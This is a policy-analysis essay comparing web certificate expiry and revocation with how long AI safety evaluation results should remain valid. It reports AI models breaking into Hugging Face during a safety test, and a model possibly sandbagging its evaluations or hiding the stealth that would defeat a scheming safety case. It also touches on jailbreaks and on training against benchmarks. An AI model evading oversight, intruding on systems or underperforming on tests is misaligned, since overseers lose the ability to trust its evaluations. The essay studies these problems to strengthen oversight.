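The default lifetime is about to change as well. According to Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), certificates issued from February 10, 2027 will last 64 days unless the owner chooses a shorter period. Let's Encrypt expects the last 90-day certificate to expire on May 11, 2027, and won't revoke any certificates to speed up the change. The default will fall again, to 45 days, in February 2028.

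Let's Encrypt is cutting the time it can reuse a domain check even more sharply, from 30 days to 10 in February 2027 and to seven hours a year later. Adding this reuse period to the certificate's lifetime gives a maximum age for the evidence of 120 days today, 74 days from 2027 and a little over 45 days from 2028. Nearly all of the 2028 maximum will come from the certificate's lifetime.

### Is 47 days worth the trouble?

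HARICA objected more broadly that the forum had not shown how often the facts in a certificate change. People sometimes change their names, but countries still issue passports for five or ten years, because making everyone renew annually would cost a great deal and prevent very little fraud. HARICA asked what share of domains changes hands each year. If the share is very small, it argued, the forum should concentrate on those domains, for instance by having authorities ask domain registrars about changes of ownership.

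This would replace a fixed date with an event that triggers invalidation. It could work well for domain sales, which registrars know about, but it would not reveal a stolen key or a mistake by the authority. HARICA thought revocation was the right remedy for mistakes, since an authority that checks domains badly will repeat its errors however often it checks. That is true until someone finds the fault, but after that, short lifetimes remove the bad certificates even where revocation fails.

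HARICA, a certificate authority, was willing to shorten certificate lifetimes to 100 days but not to 47. It expected to issue about eight times as many certificates as before and doubted that the public logs that record them could handle the volume. It voted for the final proposal anyway.

Several of the authorities that abstained accepted shorter lifetimes in general but not the final reduction to 47 days. SECOM, a Japanese authority, said it could not explain to customers why the limit should be 47 days rather than 90. TWCA, from Taiwan, thought that site owners who failed to automate renewal might give up encryption. Helme considers this fear unreasonable and argues that renewing by hand is already impractical at 90 days. IdenTrust was unconvinced that shorter lifetimes improve security for certificates that also confirm a company's identity, which take more manual work to issue.

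Huston argues that 47 days is still far too long. Attackers now finish in minutes or hours, so a cut from 90 days to 45 makes little difference to them. If a key is equally likely to be stolen on any day of its certificate's life, the thief has on average half that lifetime left to use it. That is 199 days for a 398-day certificate, about 23 for a 47-day one and three for a six-day one, all long enough for an attacker who needs only a few hours.

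Huston is probably right about quick attacks, but his argument doesn't address all of the ballot's reasons. A certificate held by a domain's former owner is a danger until it expires, so cutting the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 is a large improvement. The same applies to mistakes that certificate authorities discover months later. The case for going from 100 days to 47 is weaker, and rests largely on forcing site owners who still renew by hand to automate.

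### When renewal fails

Renewing certificates more often gives owners more chances to miss a renewal. When they do, browsers warn visitors away from a site that may be safe. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) reports that on August 31, 2026, customers found that Outlook could no longer connect to Microsoft 365, and that the error messages suggested Microsoft had forgotten to renew a certificate.

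Encryption Consulting cites a DigiCert survey in which 45% of organisations had certificate-related downtime in the past year, and 37.5% had traced an outage to an expired certificate. DigiCert sells certificates and software to manage them, so it benefits from alarming figures, but such outages are clearly common.

The 2019 proposal blamed long lifetimes for some missed renewals, because owners who replace a certificate every two years forget how or when to do it. Short lifetimes can also lead to missed renewals when people renew by hand. A yearly task is easy to forget, but one that comes round every six weeks is tedious unless software does it. The owners most at risk are those who believe they have automated renewal but have set it up badly.

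*Let's Encrypt certificates drop to 64 days in February* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of this problem by DevOps Daily, which requested real 64-day certificates and recorded when various renewal programs would replace them. Current versions, which get their renewal timing from Let's Encrypt, would renew around day 42. Some older set-ups of a program called acme.sh would renew only after the certificate had expired. A program that renews every 60 days may have worked for years with 90-day certificates, which leave it 30 days to spare. It has only four days to spare with a 64-day certificate, and it would renew a 45-day certificate 15 days late.

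Short lifetimes also make websites more dependent on their certificate authority. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing about two-thirds of the way through a certificate's life, which leaves 30 days to fix problems with a 90-day certificate, 15 with a 45-day one and only two with a six-day one. Encryption Consulting reports that a fault stopped Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates for about two and a half hours on May 8, 2026. That was harmless even for six-day certificates, but some of them would expire if an outage lasted a long weekend. Because Let's Encrypt is the largest authority, such an outage would affect a large part of the web.

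Another objection is that owners burdened with frequent renewals may let compromised certificates expire instead of revoking them. Hardman (2024), who promotes a rival technology, raises this concern in *Why X509 Certs Should Be Secondary Evidence of Org Identity*. He imagines a company that never revokes a certificate when it loses control of a key. With one-year certificates, the company operates with a compromised key for an average of six months after each loss. With weekly certificates, this falls to three and a half days, but the company has to renew 52 times as often.

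This is a reasonable worry for a 47-day certificate, since waiting for it to expire instead of revoking it could leave users exposed for six weeks. But most owners were already failing to revoke after Heartbleed, when lifetimes were much longer. The upkeep is also much lighter when it is automated. Shorter lifetimes make customers less safe if a bank that would have revoked at once now waits, but they make customers safer when the owner would never have revoked.

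### What revocation is still needed for

Short lifetimes make revocation lists easier to deliver, because an authority can drop a revoked certificate from its list once the certificate expires. If authorities revoked the same number of certificates each day, replacing 398-day certificates with 47-day ones would make the lists about an eighth as long.

If a bank learns on the second day of a 47-day certificate that it has been stolen, the bank can't wait for it to expire. Refusing to renew the certificate blocks the next one but leaves the current one valid. Switching to short-lived certificates after the theft doesn't help if the stolen one is long-lived, because the thief can keep presenting it. Topalovic and colleagues suggested that browsers remember which sites use short-lived certificates and reject long-lived ones from those sites.

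Chrome's built-in revocation list was kept for urgent cases, including revoking the certificates that authorities use to sign other certificates. These signing certificates usually last for years, and a thief who steals one of their keys can produce new website certificates at will, so short lifetimes for website certificates offer no protection.

A thief who briefly takes over a domain may pass the domain check and obtain a certificate. Under the old rules, the authority could keep renewing it for 398 days without repeating the check, long after the real owner had recovered the domain. With a ten-day limit on reusing a check, the renewals stop within ten days, but the last certificate could still last another 47 days unless the owner gets it revoked.

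Authorities also use revocation to correct their own mistakes, whether or not anyone is in danger. In October 2026, GoDaddy revoked 403,643 certificates because of an error in its documentation, and browsers began warning visitors away from government sites (Antipov, *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*, 2026). One customer told its users that nobody had compromised its certificate and that the revocation was purely a compliance issue (Pingoru, *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked*, 2026). A 47-day limit would not have spared these sites, because the forum gives authorities at most five days to revoke a certificate.

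Revocation adds almost nothing once a certificate's lifetime is short enough. Huston puts the threshold at about a week, since browsers may take that long to learn of a revocation anyway. In *Short-Lived Certificate Ballot*, a 2015 forum discussion, one participant objected that certificates without status checks would be the first that nobody could revoke, and preferred short-lived certificates with a stapled status reply. Unmitigated Risk points out that short lifetimes and revocation can be combined, because a browser that checks for revocation will check a short-lived certificate like any other. The browser can find a revocation only if the authority publishes one.

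## How far does the comparison with web certificates hold?

The web moved to shorter certificate lifetimes because revocation notices rarely reached browsers and renewal had become almost free. Neither condition necessarily holds for AI evaluation results, so it helps to first work out which roles in the two systems correspond.

| Role | Web certificate | AI evaluation result |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A website's domain name and key | An AI system, including its scaffold and safeguards |
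| Claim | This key belongs with this domain name | The system can or cannot do something, or tends to behave in some way, under stated conditions |
| Issuer | A certificate authority | The developer, a government institute or an outside firm |
| Relying party | The browser, acting for its user | Customers, regulators, insurers and the public |
| Who can punish a bad issuer | Browser makers | Almost nobody yet |

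Web certificates and AI safety evaluations differ most in what is being checked. A certificate authority can directly observe whether an applicant controls a domain, and the answer is yes or no. Even a fraudster can get a valid certificate for a domain they control. AI safety evaluators face a harder question, closer to whether the site is safe to deal with. They have to infer the answer, often from a model's failure to show a dangerous capability in tests that may have been too weak to reveal it.

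A short validity period limits how long people rely on a finding that is no longer true, but it doesn't help when a finding was wrong from the start and evaluators renew it with the same faulty test.

### The price of a renewal

A web certificate can be free, and a domain check is now automated and takes less than a minute, according to Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a limited audit of one frontier AI system would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take a few weeks to a few months. A moderate audit, which also covers the company's wider practices, would take months and cost $1 million or more. Continuous auditing could cost several million dollars a year.

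If AI results lasted 47 days, as web certificates will from 2029, limited audits would cost about $2.3 million to $4.7 million a year for each system. A leading developer could afford that, but time would be a bigger problem. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls at least 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators would have to start the next test within 19 days of finishing the last one, and a two-month audit would take longer than its result stayed valid.

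Repeat audits may become cheaper as evaluators automate their work and reuse earlier work. But Brundage and colleagues think rising stakes could justify more spending on computing, which may cancel the savings. *The Price of Progress* (2025) similarly found that the price of reaching a given level of performance on ordinary benchmarks has fallen sharply, while the cost of running a benchmark has stayed the same or risen. For some models, running a single set of software tasks now costs thousands of dollars.

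Computing alone can cost as much as the estimate for a whole limited audit. In July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, METR's investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for access to a model over the internet. An investigation like this probably needs more computing than a routine retest, so its cost is a poor guide to the normal price.

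### Too few evaluators, too little access

The EU code allows for a possible shortage of qualified evaluators. Developers must normally have independent outsiders test their models, but they are exempt if they search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone suitable. Brundage and colleagues also describe a small pool of experts, many of whom own shares in AI companies. Excluding every shareholder could leave too few auditors, so the paper recommends only that lead auditors not directly own shares in the company they are auditing.

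Outside testers also get little time with each model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which an AI model researched and a person spot-checked, lists three working days for AISI with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio with GPT-5.5. METR had the longest documented window for a recent model. It received access to GPT-5 four weeks before release and spent three weeks testing it.

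Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that researchers often share one connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. Developers could solve much of this problem by giving researchers access earlier and raising the limits, but hiring more evaluators would not solve it.

A website owner can usually renew a lapsed certificate the same day, but a developer whose evaluation result lapsed might have to wait weeks for a qualified team, which would then be under pressure to approve the renewal after a superficial check. Anthropic gave up its three-month interval partly because frequent testing interfered with thorough testing. For results that take a lot of work to produce, this is a good reason to allow longer validity periods and rely on revocation for problems that arise between renewals.

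### Tests that wear out

A certificate authority can repeat a domain check indefinitely without making it less reliable, because it usually asks the applicant to publish a new random value each time. Someone who passed last year but has since lost the domain can't use the old value to pass again.

Safety tests mostly consist of fixed tasks, and a developer may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. Tests also become too easy as models improve. It can be hard to tell which of these explains a high score. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies could be training on it.

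Evaluators can slow this down. The EU code forbids developers from storing or analysing inputs and outputs from outside evaluators' tests without express permission. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding canary data, distinctive text that lets evaluators detect later whether a model has trained on the test. But even a secret test can still become too easy as models improve, and then somebody has to write a harder one.

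Making a benchmark harder can be very expensive. A client asked Chris Canal's evaluation company, EquiStamp, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. A frontier AI company dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet.

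A frozen model cannot train on a test or become more capable after it, so evaluators can safely reuse the same tasks. They will mostly get the same result, though, because only the scaffolds, budgets and attacks available to outsiders have changed since the first test. To learn anything new, evaluators have to update these in the test, which makes the renewal almost a new evaluation. An expiry date on a capability result is therefore of little use unless the rules also state what evaluators must update before they renew it.

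### Who can punish the issuer?

Website owners choose their certificate authority and often pay it, which creates much the same conflict of interest as in AI auditing. The difference is that browser makers can put a bad authority out of business. Zeltser recounts how they stopped trusting the Dutch authority DigiNotar after hackers used it to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates in 2011. Chrome dropped Symantec's old certificates in 2018, although Symantec had been one of the world's largest authorities. In 2024, Google and Mozilla announced that they would reject new certificates from Entrust after years of compliance failures.

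AI developers often assess their own models, and they decide which outsiders may test them before release. Evaluators "have to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. OpenAI gave METR $400,000 in free credits while METR was investigating the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have since been expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), though questions remain about the field's independence.

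California has started to regulate the issuers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September. One sets criteria for independent verification organisations, which the state must begin certifying by January 2028. The other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out covered audits. The register resembles a browser's list of trusted authorities, but it applies only to audits needed to comply with state law. Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should define an adequate audit. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could go further and revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. They would like several governments to endorse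 its standards and appoint board members, so that no single government could control it.

DigiCert hesitated to revoke its customers' certificates even though browser makers could have destroyed its business. A developer that issues its own evaluation results has even less reason to revoke them, because doing so would undermine its own product and it has much less to fear if it refuses. Expiry dates are somewhat more dependable, because outsiders can see when a developer misses one. But a developer that sets its own date can also move it, as Anthropic did. Neither expiry nor revocation is therefore dependable until someone outside the company controls it.

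### No browser to refuse a lapsed result

Browsers warn users when a website's certificate has expired, but AI systems have no similar warning for expired evaluations. A hospital could keep using a model for a year after its evaluation expired without being warned, which amounts to soft-fail.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes digitally signed certificates for high-risk AI systems. Each would include a cryptographic fingerprint of the audit evidence, so neither the certifier nor the operator could later deny the conditions of approval. The certifier could suspend or revoke a certificate after a serious incident or a change in the model. Insurers, regulators and operators would all see the same status, which would make a lapsed result easy to recognise, though somebody would still have to refuse to accept it.

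Telling relying parties that an evaluation result has been withdrawn should be far easier than on the web, where Mozilla counted four million revocations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the EU code and a statement in which its chairs assumed that the obligations for the most advanced models would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The chairs warned that the AI Act's computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, but a single web page could still list every withdrawn result.

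An insurer could read that page before signing a policy. It would not need an answer in milliseconds, and a criminal who wanted to misuse a model would gain little by hiding the page from the insurer. The web's problems with huge lists, slow replies and blocked queries are therefore weak arguments against revoking AI results. Its problems with certificate authorities that delay revocation are much more relevant.

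### One attack, many results

Certificates usually stop being trustworthy one at a time, although Heartbleed and mistakes by certificate authorities have affected huge numbers at once. AI evaluation results may be more likely to become invalid together, because a new jailbreak technique or a better scaffold can work on several companies' models. Brundage and colleagues say that even a multi-year audit with full access could miss weaknesses common to the whole industry, such as an unknown flaw in widely used open-source code or in the best alignment techniques.

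The EU code can also make one model's compliance depend on another's. It exempts models that are at least as safe as a reference model from some requirements, including outside testing. If the reference model loses that status, a developer relying on it has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. The closest web equivalent is the theft of a certificate authority's signing key, which casts doubt on every certificate signed with it.

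A six-month deadline is much longer than the web's five-day limit for revoking faulty certificates, but a shorter one might be impossible to meet. If a new attack cast doubt on ten models at once, and only two teams could retest them, each taking four weeks per model, the last result would arrive after 20 weeks.

A fixed expiry date gives little protection when an attack becomes public, since a result with five months left would stay valid for all five. Someone needs the power to withdraw or suspend it sooner. Fixed dates do have a practical advantage, because regulators can stagger them so that evaluators don't have to renew everything at once.

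### When nobody can repeat the test

A certificate authority can check a website that needs a certificate because the site is still running, but outsiders who used an AI model over the internet can no longer test it once the provider retires it. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, examined 22 retirements by three providers and found that the models had a median life of about 16 months. The longest life was about 40 months, which is shorter than the four or five years a certificate can last under the AI Act. A high-risk product built on one of those models could therefore still hold a valid certificate after the model was retired, when nobody could rerun the original system to check it.

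A model's retirement date depends on where a customer runs it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own services in February 2026, but Google Cloud kept it available for longer. A developer may still have the weights after retiring a model from a service, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep testing it.

An evaluation result may still matter after the provider retires the model, because an investigator may want to know whether a past decision was sound, or a newer model's safety case may rely on a comparison with the old one. Many evaluations also use a second model to grade the answers. If that grader is retired, evaluators cannot repeat the test exactly, even when the tested model is still available.

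Replacing the grader could change the score. Ku and Siddiqui reanalysed 50 cases, none of them safety tests, in which models had to approve or decline something. Switching from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-OSS 120B, a replacement that the hosting company recommended, reversed 19 of the 50 decisions, and approvals fell from 23 to 6. The models ran with different settings, which may explain part of the gap. Chance explains very little of it, because repeating a case three times with the same model rarely changed the decision.

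EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and logs under their control for at least six months, but it doesn't require them to keep the model available. After a model is retired, an issuer can still revoke a finding, because that doesn't involve running the model, but can renew it only if the developer has kept the model and the grader for evaluators to use. It would make sense for a result that needs retesting to expire no later than the last day on which anyone can retest the model.

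### Could cheap automated tests stand in for renewal?

Under the code that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations at chosen trigger points, which can include dates. These evaluations may be automated and don't have to meet the code's full standards. A worrying result can lead to a full assessment, which doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate.

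Such tests can be very cheap. A full run of *ResearchGym* (2026), which measures how well AI agents carry out real AI research, costs a little over $300 in API credits and about $360 in computing time. Running it every week for a year would cost about $34,000, roughly a ninth of the lowest estimate for one limited audit.

The savings often come from leaving out the hardest tasks. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Running it on nine models cost $125,606, and just over half of that went on the 125 of its 341 tasks that at most one model could solve. Dropping those tasks would roughly halve the cost, but the test could then miss a new model's first success on a task that no other model had solved. In a safety evaluation, the hardest tasks are the most likely to show that a model is approaching a danger threshold.

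Failed attempts accounted for 62% of the spending. Reassurance that a model lacks dangerous capabilities comes mainly from failed attempts, so it may be the most expensive part of an evaluation to renew.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) argues that the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind their capabilities, and calls for public, standardised testing tools that customers and small research groups could run themselves. These tools would quickly become unreliable because developers could train on them, so evaluators would need private tests as well.

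Quick tests are best at detecting changes in the system. A weekly run could show that a provider had replaced the model, that refusals had dropped or that someone had switched off a filter. It would probably miss that an attacker was using a new scaffold. A pass shows that the system still behaves much as it did in the original evaluation, but not that the evaluation's conclusion was right or that the threats have stayed the same.

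An automated domain check renews the whole claim behind a web certificate. A partial AI test renews only the assumption that the system has not changed, which is more like reissuing a certificate based on an old domain check. The full evaluation therefore needs its own age limit, as the domain check does on the web. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division, with automated monitoring of fast-changing behaviour and a deep assessment once or twice a year of slower-moving matters such as company governance.

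### Which lessons carry over

The web sets separate limits on the age of a certificate and the age of the evidence behind it. This carries over well to AI evaluations, because a new report can rest on an old evaluation. The 47-day certificate lifetime does not carry over, at least for full evaluations, because nobody can repeat them that quickly and cheaply. The web also relies on expiry to make up for poor revocation. That doesn't carry over either, because withdrawals of AI results would be easy to publish, and a single attack could discredit many results long before they expire.

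Enforcement is also necessary, as code signing shows. Software publishers use certificates to sign programs, but Zeltser points out that browsers don't enforce rules for these certificates as they do for website certificates, no equivalent public log exists, and much commercial software still depends on long-lived certificates. Bad certificate authorities also lose trust more slowly. AI evaluation results are currently closer to code signing than to website certificates, and adding an expiry date will change little unless customers, insurers or regulators start refusing expired results.

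## Can a result depend on conditions instead of a date?

An alternative to expiry dates and revocation is to list the assumptions behind a result and rely on it for as long as they hold. An expiry date invalidates a result even if nothing has changed, while revocation depends on somebody deciding to withdraw it.

Someone who tests a coding agent might assume that it runs one particular model, that its filters are on and that it has no internet access. If the owner then connects it to the internet, the result lapses that day, however old it is. If nothing changes, nobody has to pay for a retest.

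### Live certification

Brundage and colleagues call their version of this idea live certification. Each certificate lists the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. It also defines in advance which changes are material, meaning important enough to require a new evaluation. The company warns its auditor about planned changes. After a material change, the certificate automatically drops to a lower status until someone has reviewed it.

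Auditors would check each condition about as often as it is likely to change:

| What auditors check | How it changes | When they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security, incident response | Slowly | In depth, once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases, further training, incidents | In distinct steps | After each event |
| The live model's behaviour, its configuration, how people use it | Constantly | Continuously, with automated monitoring that raises an alert |

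Speed is not the only consideration, since a condition that greatly affects the risk may deserve more frequent checks.

Other industries already attach conditions to certificates and approvals. A company with an information security certificate has to maintain its controls between audits and correct weaknesses as they appear. An aviation organisation has to apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. But AI developers may update their systems far more often, and the effects can be subtle or build up gradually.

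### A register of evidence

A company with dozens of evaluation results needs a way to work out which of them a change affects. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes an Evidence Validity Register for this purpose. Each record in the register covers one piece of evidence and contains:

- the claim, with pointers to the test that supports it
- the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory, controls and monitoring
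- the operating conditions during the test and the uncertainty of the result
- the date of the evidence and the name of its owner
- a review-by date and, optionally, a later hard expiry date
- the events that would invalidate the evidence and the retest they would require
- the components on which the evidence depends, and any permission to operate the system that relies on it.

The owner reviews the evidence on the review-by date, or earlier if one of the listed components changes. After the hard expiry date, the evidence can no longer support the claim. Permission to operate the system cannot outlast any of the evidence it depends on.

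Whoever writes the record labels each component critical, relevant or peripheral to the result. When a component changes, someone classes the change as a patch, a minor change or a major one. The register then gives a default outcome, which a company can make stricter:

| Size of the change | Critical component | Relevant component | Peripheral component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
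| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"No effect" means the company only logs the change. "Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the company must rerun the test before anyone uses the evidence for new decisions, although the evidence can still support an existing permission until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim, which becomes unresolved. If the claim concerns serious or irreversible harm, the system can't have full permission to operate until someone resolves the claim.

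Srivastava applies the table to four records and four possible changes for an imaginary customer-service agent that issues refunds. Only six of the 16 combinations call for action, and only one makes the evidence invalid. A rule that restarted every test after every change would have required 16 retests. The example shows how the register could save work, but not how much it would save in practice, because Srivastava chose the dependencies. Nobody has yet tested the register on a real system.

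### Adding a web browser to a coding agent

Suppose a company has a coding agent that can read its code, edit it and run tests, but cannot reach the internet. The engineers want to give it a web browser so that it can look up documentation. They class this as a major change to the agent's tools. The company's register might then produce these outcomes:

| Existing finding | Importance of the tools to it | Outcome |
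|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot send the company's code to outsiders | Critical | Invalid |
| The agent fixes 70% of the bugs in a test set | Relevant | Retest |
| Human reviewers catch faulty changes to the code | Peripheral | Review |
| The server stops the agent from approving its own changes | None, because the server enforces this | No effect |

The first finding was true only because the agent had no connection to the outside world. The engineers could try to make the finding true again by blocking uploads from the browser, but under R-BED each new safeguard is a claim that needs its own evidence. If testers try 299 times to get code past the block and fail every time, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts would succeed. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, they would need 2,995 failed attempts. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and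 resemble those the agent will face in use, which is hard to ensure when a real attacker can keep inventing new methods.

The bug-fixing result needs a retest, and under R-BED a company cannot use evidence that needs a retest to expand what a system may do. If the case for switching the browser on relies on this result, the company has to rerun the test first.

All of this depends on how the company describes the agent's tools. If the records list only the code editor and the test runner, then on a literal reading of the rules, adding the browser would not affect any record. The company needs to list the whole set of tools, or the lack of internet access, as a dependency. R-BED requires a retest after any change larger than a patch if a record lists no dependencies, but an owner could avoid that rule by listing a single component that rarely changes.

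Small changes can also add up. If a prompt is relevant but not critical, patches to it don't affect the record, so a hundred patches could completely rewrite the prompt without a review. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and leaves each company to set its own limit on accumulated changes.

### Who has to prove that a change is harmless?

Under R-BED, a change to a component that a record doesn't list has no effect on that record. Aviation starts from the opposite assumption. DO-330 is a standard for qualifying the software tools that aircraft developers use in place of manual work, such as a program that checks whether code follows their coding rules. Developers have to show that such a tool is dependable, because a faulty one could let an error through to the aircraft.

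Zietsman describes how the standard treats a tool that someone wants to use again:

- If nothing has changed, the qualification still holds.
- If only the environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply. Otherwise, the applicant must requalify the tool.
- If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must requalify it, but can use an impact analysis to limit the work to the parts affected.

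A change to the tool, whatever its size, matters only if it affects the link between the tool's output and the safety objective that the output supports. Redesigning all of a code checker's menus might leave that link intact, but altering one line of its checking rules could break it.

*OS and Platform Independent Tool Qualification in Safety Critical Systems* (Kumar, Eswaran and colleagues, 2022) describes the same rule for a changed environment. An applicant who can't prove that a new version of an operating system is equivalent to the old one has to requalify the tool. This supports Zietsman's account, though the two sources are not fully independent. Zietsman takes the three cases from work by the aviation software specialist Frédéric Pothon and others, and Kumar and colleagues list a guide by Pothon among their references.

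Kumar and colleagues also warn that the analysis and requalification can cost more than the system under development. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains how the standard should make some renewals easier. The standard separates the duties of the tool's developer from those of its user, who checks that the tool works in the environment where it will run. After a workstation upgrade, much of the new work should therefore be the user's checks.

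AI evaluations could divide the work in a similar way. A developer would test the model, and a bank that uses it would test its own scaffold, permissions and controls. If the bank changed its scaffold, it would repeat its own tests and check whether the developer's findings still applied.

Under the aviation rule, the engineers who want to add a browser would have to show that each of the four findings still holds. This protects against a dependency that nobody thought to list, but it takes more work. It is also harder to prove that two versions are equivalent for an AI system than for a conventional code checker. A code checker should give the same output for the same file, so engineers can compare its results in the old and new environments. An AI agent may answer differently each time, so its evaluators can only compare rates over many runs.

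Zietsman accepts that aviation's methods break down for AI systems as a whole, and applies the rule only to the written instructions that govern them, such as a system prompt. Applying the rule to evaluation results would extend it beyond that use. The burden of proof carries over well, because the company that makes a change usually knows most about it, but the standard of proof would have to be statistical.

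### Certificates and agent profiles

Outsiders need something simpler to check than a register full of records. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes a certificate that covers one AI system in one use and jurisdiction, and contains an expiry date and a revocation status. The grounds for suspending or revoking it include a serious incident, a change beyond the system's approved scope, evidence that turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, and new thresholds from a regulator. A public, tamper-evident log would record each revocation.

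*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile for each AI agent that a financial institution uses. The profile records how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. Each profile has a validity period and a machine-readable invalidation list, which separates changes that void the profile from those that need a partial retest and those that are cosmetic. A profile would ordinarily become void if the agent moved into a new area of work, gained a more dangerous type of action or lost a critical control, or if a new model or scaffold could alter the tested behaviour.

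In one example, a coding agent's profile lasts for a month or until a material change to its model, tools or controls, whichever comes first. Adding a browser would probably void the whole profile, whereas R-BED would keep some of the evidence valid. The profile is easier for customers to use, since they only have to know whether it is valid, but R-BED is more useful to engineers deciding what to retest.

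Both proposals include automatic suspension. The certificate scheme scores each AI system on matters such as risk and human control, and would automatically suspend or revoke a certificate if a score fell below the legal minimum. Hsu and colleagues imagine a bank whose supplier releases a new version of a model. The change matches an entry on the invalidation list, so the profile is suspended until a retest, and the bank's governance committee can see the suspension the same day.

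A certificate handles evidence that was wrong from the start better than a profile does. In the study of children's voices, a faulty software library spoiled the recordings before the model received them. Finding such a fault would be a reason to revoke a certificate, but it would not ordinarily void a profile, because the changes that do so all concern the agent and its set-up. A profile's invalidation list could easily include the discovery of a faulty test, and probably should.

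Shared platforms create a further problem. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its Eliza platform. Under the proposal, a platform like this would have its own profile, and if that profile became void, the profiles of all agents relying on the platform would become void too. This would deal with a shared fault immediately, but the bank might have to recheck a huge number of agents at the same time.

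### What would invalidate DeepMind's safety case?

Conditions can also apply to a whole safety case. A safety case that engineers keep updating while the system is in use is often called a dynamic safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which reviews the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommends something similar for AI. Developers would state which events require a reassessment, collect reports of odd behaviour and near misses, and define the model version, uses and capability levels for which the argument holds.

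The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then used the Assurance 2.0 method to break the case into claims, arguments and evidence, and searched for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn a conclusion. They also worked out their own routes to severe harm and wrote three counter-cases against important parts of DeepMind's argument. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

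DeepMind limited the case's validity to immediate successors of the model within four months. The reviewers considered this limit informal because DeepMind had not tied it to anything measurable. They wanted DeepMind to state in the case what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

They also found that DeepMind had not said whether "AI model" included the scaffold, long-term memory and tools. Until a developer specifies this, nobody can say whether giving the model a web browser changes the system that the safety case covers, so a list of triggers is of little use.

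Observed behaviour is an unreliable trigger for revoking this safety case, which rests on the model being unable to cause severe harm covertly. A model that became stealthy enough to do so might also hide the behaviour that would invalidate the case. A higher score on a stealth test would probably give an earlier warning than misconduct in use, but the reviewers point out that DeepMind had not ruled out the model deliberately underperforming on its tests.

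The argument could also fail without any change in the model. DeepMind assumed that an AI under ordinary oversight would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. The reviewers cite Knight Capital as a counterexample. The trading firm lost over $460 million in 2012 when its faulty software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, though nobody involved was being stealthy. If the comparison is sound, DeepMind's premise was wrong from the start, and monitoring Gemini for new abilities would not have revealed the error. The triggers for a safety case therefore need to include evidence against its premises, even from accidents that involve no AI.

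### Changes that nobody reports

A condition offers little protection if nobody checks it. Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons were off for 11 months in its exchanges with contractors. A certificate that depended on those filters should have lapsed on the first day, but that would have required the company to notice they were off. A company that notices a change may also have a commercial reason to call it minor.

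Outsiders have few ways to check whether a system has changed. Brundage and colleagues report that new techniques may be able to detect significant changes to a model's weights from its answers alone. There has been little research on whether outsiders can reliably detect a new system prompt or a change to a filter. Alternatively, auditors could work inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and the most important financial institutions. The company could also commit in advance to a tamper-evident digital fingerprint of its system, so that a later substitution could be detected. Brundage and colleagues expect this kind of continuous checking at their two highest levels of assurance, neither of which is feasible yet.

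### No agreed measure of a material change

Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding whether an error is material. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on an equivalent for AI, such as how large a gain in capability should require a new certificate. Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes require a full evaluation and which need only a limited retest. R-BED's table is less precise than it looks, because someone still has to decide whether a change is a patch, minor or major.

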